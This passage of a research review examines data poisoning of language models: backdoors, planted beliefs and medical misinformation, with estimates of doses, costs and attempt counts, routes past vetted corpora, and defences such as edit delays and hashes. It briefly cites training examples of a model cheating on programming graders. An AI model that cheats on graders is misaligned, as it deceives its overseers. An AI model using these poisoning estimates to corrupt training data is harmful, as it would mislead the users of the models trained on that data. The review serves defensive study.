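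The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after clean training turned the models into chatbots. The headings give the percentage of pretraining tokens that were poisoned.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
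| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before later training, the highest dose added about 20 points at every model size. The lowest dose appears to affect larger models more, but they also trained on more poison because the amount of training data grew with model size, at about 40 tokens per parameter.

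The pattern is simpler when the poison is counted in tokens instead of percentages. The smallest model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those doses, the scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Model size and dose vary together here, so this is not a clean test, but the figures suggest that the absolute amount of poison matters for opinions as well as for backdoors. About 5,000 comments of the planted length would add up to 260,000 tokens. By the team's estimate, posting that many would take almost 4 million attempts.

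Later training removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Across all doses, those two kept a shift of between 0.9 and 3.3 points, which is hard to tell from chance with 20 test questions per pair. Poison without labels such as "Q" and "A" would look most natural in a comment section. It shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before later training, but none of that shift remained afterwards.

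This is more reassuring than Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also spread their poison more thinly, dividing among 100 comparisons the same 0.1 percent that Graf and colleagues used for one. The two teams used different data for later training, which may explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' largest model is tiny by current standards, so their results don't show whether a modern chatbot would keep a planted opinion.

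### What rewriting removes

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted text in pages that had passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

After rewriting, gibberish survived in only 1.2 percent of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in only 6.7 percent. But slanted claims about rival companies survived in 65.3 percent, because a faithful paraphrase keeps what a passage asserts. Rewriting therefore works fairly well against backdoors that depend on strange strings, but poorly against false statements in normal prose. It would also work poorly against a malicious edit to a vetted passage, unless the rewriting model detected that the claim was false.

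### A theory in which the percentage matters

In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, examined how poison affects a model's general quality. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included either gibberish or passages that switched from English to French. They then measured how much worse each model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

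Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants for a given model and point in training. Doubling the share doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

By standard reasoning, the exponent a should be 2. Training on clean text brings a model to a minimum of the loss. A little poison shifts the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. The exponents the team measured were not whole numbers, so this explanation must be incomplete.

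The researchers think the missing ingredient is that much of what a model learns comes from rare but informative examples. They built a simplified learner, for which they could calculate the damage exactly, that limits the influence of extreme examples. A low limit throws away real information and a high one lets in more poison. The best compromise gives a fractional exponent, which depends on how much clean data the learner has for each thing it must learn:

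- with ample clean data, a = 2 − 2/q
- with scarce clean data, a = q/(q + 2)

The number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. If q is 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a hundredth when clean data is ample, but only to a tenth when it is scarce. A single poisoned example can outweigh a few clean ones, but plenty of clean examples dilute it.

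This seems to conflict with the finding that 250 documents work at any size. If damage depends on the percentage of data that is poisoned, a fixed number of documents should do less harm as collections grow. With an exponent of 1, 250 documents would do about 22 times less harm in Souly and colleagues' 260-billion-token run than in their 12-billion-token run.

But the two teams measured different things. Halder and colleagues measured performance on clean text and did not test whether a trigger worked. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor can work almost every time without affecting ordinary performance. The two results can therefore both be true if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and general damage depends on their share of the collection. The theory does not cover planted beliefs, and applying it to real language models requires assumptions that the researchers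 have not yet confirmed.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In January 2026 a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty code. The group wants to damage machine intelligence, which it regards as a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the group's members work for major American AI companies, but the only source for this is one insider who spoke to *The Register*, a technology news site.

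When the project began, it was unclear how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a standard pipeline kept most of one tool's output, which suggests that filtering might not be easy. But code that gets past a filter may still not harm a model. Poison Fountain aims to lower general quality and plants no trigger, so the result about 250 documents does not apply to it. If the effect depends on the percentage of poisoned text, the group would have to supply far more text to affect a collection of 36 trillion tokens, and developers might fairly easily recognise a large volume of code from one supplier.

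Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed web addresses to poison training data. In 2022 and 2023, they checked two image collections for sites that had changed both owner and content. They found no malicious cases, though one new owner was showing advertisements. The search covered only images, and a backdoor in a language model would be harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

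## Are well-known facts harder to corrupt than obscure ones?

Well-known facts seem harder to corrupt, because a false statement about one of them competes with many true ones. In the most direct test, the same amount of poison raised a model's error rate by 35 percentage points on famous topics and 54 points on obscure ones. That gap is much smaller than we would expect if only the ratio of false to true statements mattered. Researchers have changed famous facts in experiments, but in most cases they added the falsehoods after pretraining, when few true statements were present to compete with them.

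### The redundancy argument

Almost nothing in the training data contradicts a backdoor like the one that took only about 250 documents to plant, because ordinary text rarely contains its trigger. But to teach a model the wrong capital for a country, an attacker would have to outweigh all the travel guides, news reports and school lessons that name the right one.

The difference is easy to calculate for a model that only matches the frequencies in its training text. If the text contains F false statements of a fact and T true ones, and all the false ones agree, the model gives the false answer a probability of

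F / (F + T)

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 statements that the capital of France is Marseille, and the training text names Paris as the capital 1,000,000 times. The false answer gets a probability of 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.1 percent. If the attacker instead plants 1,000 false statements about a small company's founding year, which the text gives correctly only 20 times, the false answer gets a probability of 1,000 / 1,020, or about 98 percent.

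To make the true and false answers equally likely, the attacker would need a million false statements about France but only 20 about the company. If planted comments reach training data 0.13 percent of the time, as Graf and colleagues estimate, the attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 770 million pages for France and 15,000 for the company.

Larger collections add to this protection. If developers gather ten times as much text and the number of true statements about the capital grows in proportion, the false capital's probability falls to 0.01 percent. The probability of the company's false founding year stays at 83 percent.

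The calculation leaves out indirect evidence, which also helps protect famous facts. Many passages that don't say which city is France's capital still mention that the president lives in Paris or that foreign embassies are there, which is evidence against the claim about Marseille.

### How closely models follow the counts

The probability a model gives a claim depends to some extent on how often the claim appears in its training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes an experiment that gave four models further training on two conflicting versions of the same facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 43 and 41 percent, and the other three models also split their probability almost evenly.

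How often a fact appears in training isn't the only thing that affects whether a model retains it. Gottesman and colleagues tracked which facts their Wikipedia-trained models learned and forgot over stretches of 20,000 training steps. The models forgot roughly 5 percent of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in a stretch, and learned 8 percent of those that appeared ten times or fewer. The researchers suspect that when a fact appears in training and how the text refers to the people and places involved also matter.

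### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

Honest mistakes often differ. One page might give a company's founding year as 1990 and another as 1992, whereas an attacker would repeat the same wrong year. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this difference matters by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

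A common way to measure a model's preference is to check how often it gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. This can be misleading when errors take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 48 percent and divides another 48 percent equally among 12 wrong ones. The correct solution beats each wrong one by 48 percent to 4, even though the model has no overall preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that his software could generate for a problem:

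share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + … + P(wrong N)]

In the example, the share is 48 / (48 + 48), or 50 percent. Half the solutions in the training text were correct, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50 percent no matter how many forms the errors took.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent on one collection of problems and 59.4 percent on a second, so training gave correct solutions a modest advantage over scattered mistakes. The advantage looks much larger on the usual measure, where the same model ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4 percent of direct comparisons. Three smaller models scored only 18.6 to 44.1 percent on the first collection, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

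When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, none of the four models favoured the correct ones, with scores from 43.5 to 48.8 percent. Krestnikov says the scores fell below 50 percent because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

He found the same pattern in ordinary prose. He trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered with consistent swaps, such as always changing France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo. When he tested the models on true and altered versions of new paragraphs, they favored the true version only 46 to 49 percent of the time.

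The one exception was a separate experiment in which a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution. There, the correct solutions held 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Krestnikov also trained larger models on problems whose wrong answers followed a pattern the models could learn. The last digit of one number in the problem determined how far the wrong answer was from the right one. For instance, if that digit was 3, the wrong answer might always be 7 too high. The table shows the correct answers' share of the probability on new problems. A share of 50 percent again means no preference.

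| How the text chose its wrong answers | 418 million parameters | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By a pattern based on one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The correct answers did worst when the models could learn the pattern. For patterns based on two or three digits, which are harder to learn, the figure was about 49 percent in the 474-million-parameter model.

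Even when they scored below 50 percent, the models gave more probability to the correct answers than to the planted ones. In the 474-million-parameter model, the split between the correct answer and the one wrong answer that the pattern produced was about 65 to 35. The score fell because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, so it may just have been less confident in its arithmetic.

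Krestnikov withdrew much of his earlier interpretation because of these results. In the first version of the paper, he had argued that models favour the truth because a correct system takes less information to describe than a collection of errors. His main evidence came from replacing one false rule with two and choosing between them at random for each problem. Correct solutions then won 79 percent of direct comparisons, up from 47 percent. But their share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The apparent gain came from splitting the errors between two forms.

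Frequency still matters for both consistent and random errors. When solutions that followed a false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false one in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 to 20 this rose to 90 percent. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct ones held 36 percent of the probability, well above the 20 percent expected if probability matched frequency. A lie that an attacker repeats therefore influences the model more than the same number of random mistakes, and so does an error that many textbooks copy from one another.

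### The same attack on famous and obscure topics

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, ran the most direct test of the redundancy argument. They paired ten famous topics with obscure ones from the same field, such as the chip companies Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They altered one detail in texts about each topic, for example changing Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990, and then further trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions and answers made from those texts.

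With 200 poisoned examples, the model's error rate on the altered details rose by 34.9 points for famous topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. It took about 40 percent fewer poisoned examples to do the same damage to obscure topics. Repeating one alteration worked better than scattering errors through the texts, which agrees with Krestnikov's results. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by less than a point, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change.

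Famous topics were harder to corrupt than obscure ones, which supports the redundancy argument, but they were much easier to corrupt than the number of true statements about them would suggest. The web probably gives Nvidia's founding year many thousands of times, so 200 false examples should hardly affect a model that weighs every statement it has ever seen. A likely explanation is that each training step fits the model to the text in that step, so true statements from earlier in training protect it only as far as it has retained them.

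Another experiment fits this explanation. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 settled facts, including the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. They varied how much of the text was false.

| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
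| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and up to about 64% |

Roughly 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither the true version nor the false one. Among the rest, the share of false answers was fairly close to the share of false text, though usually a little lower. The true statements in the models' original pretraining therefore seem to have protected them only slightly.

Churina and colleagues also report that answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found. But Churina and colleagues' sample is small, and some of their false answers may have been more believable than others. Peng and colleagues matched their topics by field, so their comparison is the better guide.

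### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

A model can repeat a planted fact without using it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, gave eight models further training on short statements about capital cities. For each of 11 countries, they added 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matching control models got extra true statements instead. In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time.

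The ratio of false to true statements explains this result fairly well. In the runs with two small Qwen models, the text also contained 465 true statements about each country, so the false ones outnumbered them by more than two to one. When the researchers added only 500 false statements, the numbers were nearly equal, and each model still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases.

Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' answers to make decisions in a guessing game. Each round has eight cards with city names, including the true capital and the false one. Software asks the model seven questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers. The rule can correct for one wrong answer, so it picks the false capital only if several answers point to it.

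With the poisoned models, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest increase, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, had the largest. The rule's tolerance for mistakes explains part of the difference from the direct tests. But even on individual questions whose answers differed between the two capitals, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fit the false one only 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for its controls.

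Wrong choices other than the false capital also became more common. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, picks of the true capital fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, while picks of the false one rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can pick a third city.

The researchers also tried to repair poisoned Qwen models by training them on true statements. When the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the repaired models chose the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct tests, but picked it in the game only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Control models with the same extra training reached 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, the repaired models picked the right capital in the game 82.7 percent of the time. True statements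 in the same text seem to have protected the models' ability to use the fact, although this comparison covers only a few small models.

### A false story about bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real piece of misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over various fire-related matters, and had charged 24 of them with lighting fires on purpose.

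The researchers further trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on text in which 100 passages based on the posts made up 1.76 percent of the tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

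Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183, so checking the model for that number would have missed most of them. Others mentioned 13 or 133 arrests. To find out which part of the posts had caused the false answers, the researchers varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led to the false claim in 58 percent of answers, while passages that gave the number as 183 but described the charges correctly never did.

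Few people outside Australia wrote about these police figures, so little other text contradicted the false passages. The claim was also easy to believe, which seems to affect how strongly a falsehood persists in a model.

### How firmly models hold false claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks and continued to assert it when challenged.

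Llama's answers stayed consistent with most of the plausible claims when challenged. It still gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F, even after the researchers told it that its training had included something false. Four rounds of argument with another model usually did not change its answers either. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before each answer made little difference.

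Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One version of Llama had learned a false law, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as wrong when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text.

A model usually adopted a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents supporting it, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model had given the false claim. This supports a broader version of the redundancy argument, in which everything a model has learned about a subject helps it resist a falsehood, including facts only indirectly related to it. Attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions made no difference.

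The documents' variety did matter. When the team replaced them with paraphrases of a single text, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but used the claim much less in related tasks. That could help explain why Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals had so little effect on decisions, since at least the small Qwen models saw them in only five sentence patterns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, under pressure, models gave up false facts supplied in a prompt more readily than those they had learned in training.

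### What carries over to pretraining from scratch

Slocum, Churina, Peng, and Tian and Rizoiu all trained already pretrained models on a high concentration of falsehoods. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs with the two small Qwen models, false statements made up about 35 percent of the tokens at the higher dose. A thousand sentences of the same length would make up less than a billionth of Qwen3's pretraining text, with true statements alongside them throughout. These experiments therefore probably exaggerate what a thousand false statements about Paris would do in a full pretraining run.

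Even a well-known fact may be vulnerable in later stages of training if the training text seldom repeats it. Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller mix of text, and some later update their models with new material. These smaller collections contain fewer true statements to counter a falsehood.

The effect of model size is unclear. Larger models resisted the attack better in Peng and colleagues' experiments, but the largest model gave false answers most often in Churina and colleagues' experiments. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones. These results are hard to compare because the three teams used different training methods and kinds of claim.

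There is less evidence from pretraining itself. Krestnikov trained his models from scratch, but they were small and learned mostly from artificial mathematics problems, and he notes that they support no conclusions about commercial models. Graf and colleagues also poisoned pretraining data, but they planted preferences between companies, and most of the effect faded in later training. None of these teams planted false statements about a famous fact during pretraining while varying the number of true ones, which would test the redundancy argument directly.

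Zhang and colleagues came closest, because they planted false factual comparisons during pretraining, among other beliefs. They used a large dose for each comparison, about 1 million tokens, or some 20,000 exchanges of 50 tokens each. The facts may also have been easy to corrupt. Texas and California are famous, but people seldom write that Texas is the larger of the two, so the planted claim that it is smaller may have met little direct contradiction. How well redundancy protects a fact depends on how often people state that fact, and a famous subject can have many facts that people rarely mention.

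## How much protection does a vetted corpus give against poisoning?

A vetted corpus blocks the easiest attacks, such as planting comments on other people's websites. It is unclear how much safer this makes a model, because the main poisoning experiments put falsehoods directly into the training data and so bypassed any vetting. Vetting also makes the corpus smaller, so each text makes up a larger share of it, and an attacker who gets past the editors can plant far less text to the same effect. However, developers can check a small corpus in ways that would be impractical for the whole web.

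### Sorting The Pile by who can write in it

The fullest attempt to connect vetting with poisoning is a medical study by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They sorted the 22 parts of The Pile, the curated collection that RefinedWeb outperformed, by how easily an outsider could slip false text into each part if someone gathered it again today. They called a part stable if people control what enters it, through peer review, expert moderation, government vetting or something similarly strict. Fifteen parts were stable, and the seven vulnerable ones were Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange, the forum Hacker News, YouTube subtitles, film and television subtitles, and a second web collection built from links that Reddit users had shared.

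The team chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They appear in the Pile more than 14 million times, according to the technology site TechSpot. *Data Poisoning*, a summary of the study by the software company AMPLYFI, reports that 27.4 percent of the medical concepts were in vulnerable parts of the Pile. Most of the rest came from PubMed's archives of medical papers and abstracts. The vulnerable share would probably be higher in a modern collection such as the Olmo 3 mix, which relies far more on web pages.

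Some of the "stable" and "vulnerable" labels are hard to defend. Books3, a collection of pirated books from a private file-sharing site, counts as stable because the site was mostly invitation-only and its active members needed more upvotes than downvotes, but the collection of Reddit links counts as vulnerable because upvotes were its only moderation. Wikipedia counts as stable because of its reputation for catching vandals, although *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* concedes in its supplement that a well-timed edit, or one to an unpopular article, could get through. The research archive arXiv is also labeled stable, but the moderation described in the supplement screens for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism, so it would not catch a wrong result. Moving Wikipedia and Books3 to the vulnerable group would raise the 27.4 percent figure.

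### What a little false medicine did

To make the poison, Alber and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 50,000 fake medical articles for each field, 5,000 on each attacked topic. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and a set of 50,000 cost less than $100.

The team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model's data was clean, while in the data for each of the other six, fake articles from one of the three fields made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the tokens. That is about 157 or 314 million tokens, so each fake article must have appeared roughly five or ten times. The researchers then gave the models short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and judged hundreds of the completions by hand.

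The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the topics the fake articles targeted. They also did worse on other medical topics.

According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10 percent of answers contained wrong information when the team lowered the share of poisoned tokens to 0.01 percent, and more than 7 percent did at 0.001 percent. These figures mean little without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, which would also get some answers wrong.

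A more useful figure comes from a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers' finding that replacing one million of those tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. This almost certainly means percentage points, since a relative rise that small would not show up in a few hundred passages. The evidence for the increase is fairly thin. Carew, who summarised the study for doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time, just under the usual cut-off of 5 percent.

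One million tokens came to 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to write. The researchers estimate that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to write. The attacker would also have to get them into the training data. If the attacker relied on comment sections, where about one attempt in 770 succeeds, that would take some 31 million attempts. The 40,000 figure also assumes that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, but the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues did not require this.

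### Why the exams missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical tests, including questions from professional licensing exams, so a developer relying on these tests would not have noticed the poisoning. The researchers averaged the results over every ordering of the answer choices, because models tend to favour answers in certain positions.

One reason may be that the smaller models had little medical knowledge to lose. In the DataComp-LM experiments, models of about that size scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and two of the five tests are medical sections of MMLU. But *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o also scored close to clean versions after further training on poisoned data. A few hundred or a few thousand exam questions will seldom cover the particular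 claims an attacker has changed.

Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts with each prompt, and trained one model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these repairs significantly reduced the harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that they had not trained these models to follow instructions or use supplied documents well, so the same repairs might work better on a finished chatbot.

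The study gives good reason to keep medical falsehoods out of training data. It provides much less evidence about whether vetting keeps them out, because the researchers mixed the fake articles directly into the training batches, bypassing any editor or filter. To test vetting, researchers would attack a vetted corpus and a web crawl with equal effort, then compare how much false material got into each.

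### Fewer entrances, heavier texts

Without that test, the best available guide is a calculation. The table compares planting comments on the web with editing the Wikipedia passages used to make SYNTH. SYNTH's developers generated about a hundred training texts from each passage. The success rate for comments is Graf and colleagues' estimate, and the rate for edits is Carlini and colleagues' estimate for well-timed changes to English Wikipedia.

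| | Comments on web pages | Edits to seed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Planted items that must get through | 250 | 3 |
| Chance that each one does | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| Attempts needed | about 192,000 | about 46 |
| Training texts affected | 250 | 300 |

The 6.5 percent rate is too high here because it is an average over the whole encyclopedia, and SYNTH draws mostly on Wikipedia's "vital articles", which more people watch. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, the attacker would need about 4,600 edits. That is still about a fortieth of the number of comments, but Wikipedia would probably block the accounts responsible long before they made that many edits.

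This comparison covers only the amount of text, so it doesn't show that either attack would work. The 250-document result was for a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, and a model that writes questions from an encyclopedia passage would be unlikely to copy a meaningless string a hundred times. A plausible falsehood would survive rewriting far more often, but planting one takes more text. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to make an already trained model adopt a false claim. At a hundred texts per passage, an attacker would have to alter between 20 and 100 passages to support the same claim.

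Rewriting multiplies the true passages as well as the false ones, so if three passages in a million are false beforehand, about three in a million will be false afterwards. This helps an attacker only where the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the corpus. That seems to be true for simple backdoors, but nobody has settled whether it is true for planted beliefs.

A small corpus is most vulnerable on facts that it states only once. Suppose the web gives a minor scientist's birth year correctly in 20 places, and an attacker adds 100 pages with the wrong year. A model that simply matched frequencies would give the wrong year a probability of 100 / 120, or 83 percent. If a vetted corpus contains the year in a single passage and the attacker changes it, all 100 texts made from that passage will be wrong, and no correct statement of the year will remain. If a fact appears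 in 50 passages, altering one would produce 100 false texts and 4,900 true ones, so only 2 percent would be false. Most foundational facts are protected in this way, as long as the corpus repeats them.

A short list of sources also makes it easier for attackers to choose targets. Wikipedia's list of vital articles is public, and PleIAs has disclosed that it used those articles. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about open web collections, whose developers publish their sources and filters. Publishing these details helps outsiders trace a model's errors, but it also lets attackers test an attack in advance.

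### Ways past the editors

Research papers make up much of the vetted text that developers can collect freely, and businesses known as paper mills already sell fake ones in bulk. *Long COVID's Impact on Patients, Workers, & Society* cites an unpublished estimate that paper mills produced more than 400,000 articles over two decades, or 1.5 to 2 percent of all scientific papers. At that rate, the 281 billion tokens of papers and theses in Common Corpus would include 4 to 6 billion tokens of fabricated work, about as much text as English Wikipedia. Most customers want a publication to their name and have no interest in AI. The errors in their papers vary, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that varied errors do less harm than one lie repeated. However, someone who wanted to plant a particular claim could also use paper mills.

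An attacker could also change a text after the editors have approved it by breaking into a publisher's website or buying a domain name that a small publisher has let lapse. Every developer who downloaded the text afterwards would get the altered version under the publisher's name.

Vetting a corpus would not stop an employee from altering a passage after review or tampering with the finished model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, wrote false medical facts directly into a model's parameters and found that the changes carried over to related questions.

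Synthetic text can also carry poisoning from the model that wrote it. PleIAs generated SYNTH with an adapted version of Gemma 3, a Google model. If someone had poisoned Gemma 3's training data to slant its treatment of a subject, the slant could have reached thousands of SYNTH texts without any edit to Wikipedia, and reviewing the seed passages would not reveal it.

Even reviewing the finished text might not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones. One experiment used examples of a model cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. A model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, about the same as before training. When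 four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 16 percent, but only when the prompt included that instruction.

The researchers' explanation is that the task and the instruction always occur together in the poisoned set, so the model links the bad behaviour to the task in general. The clean examples show the same task without the instruction or the behaviour, so the instruction becomes the best clue to when the behaviour is wanted. A developer who tested each source separately before combining them could miss this effect. So far it has appeared only in small models and in data the researchers built for the purpose.

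Vetting one kind of text also doesn't protect the others. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in software agents and hid some of their poison in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reports that ordinary requests never triggered the resulting backdoor. A developer who took facts from textbooks and code from public repositories would still be exposed to this kind of attack.

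### Checks that a small corpus makes affordable

Waiting is the simplest defence against malicious edits. Even the one-day delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's copies would let editors undo most vandalism first. A developer who needs only 58,698 articles can wait longer, compare copies from several months and keep only the sentences that appear in all of them. Wikipedia also records the date and account behind every edit, so software could flag for a reviewer any passages that a new account changed shortly before the copy. Waiting longer does make the corpus more out of date.

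Graf and colleagues propose a version of this for the web, in which developers compare different crawls of a page and flag pages where new comments have appeared. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. These measures would reduce the risk of poisoning through comments while still letting developers train on web data, but most web pages have no public edit history.

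The greatest advantage of a small corpus is that people can read it. The table is based on the assumption that a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Text | Tokens | Working years to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH's seed passages | 80 million | 2 |
| SYNTH itself | 80 billion | 2,000 |
| Freely available vetted text | 530 billion | 13,000 |
| Olmo 3's training mix | 5.9 trillion | 150,000 |

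Checking facts takes much longer than reading, but even if it took ten times as long, twenty people could review the seed passages in a year. That would cost little compared with training a large model. The larger vetted collections are far too big for such a review, so developers who use them, or who train directly on half a trillion tokens of books and papers, have to trust the original editors.

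Spot checks work poorly when poisoned passages are rare. If an attacker has altered three passages and reviewers read a random tenth of the corpus, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Edit histories help more because reviewers can use them to decide where to look.

Other checks protect the corpus after its developers have chosen it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom listed several in *AI Data Security* (May 2025). It recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible and recording where each item came from. Cryptographic hashes, the digital fingerprints that some image collections adopted, let a developer detect later tampering. The agencies also want anyone who revises the data to sign the change digitally, and they want changes recorded in a log that people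 can add to but not delete from, so that no insider can alter the data unnoticed.

Hashes work better for a stored corpus than for a list of web addresses, because a developer who keeps a full copy does not lose items whose web pages later change for innocent reasons. But a hash can show only that a text has not changed since someone computed the hash, so it cannot reveal a false sentence that was already in the article.

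The guidance also advises organisations that build on another company's model to ask for assurances about its training data, and to consider requiring formal certification that the data contains no known poison. That would cover the models that write synthetic text, but backdoors are hard to find, so certified data could still contain some undetected poison. AI companies are not obliged to follow the guidance, which is aimed mainly at government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

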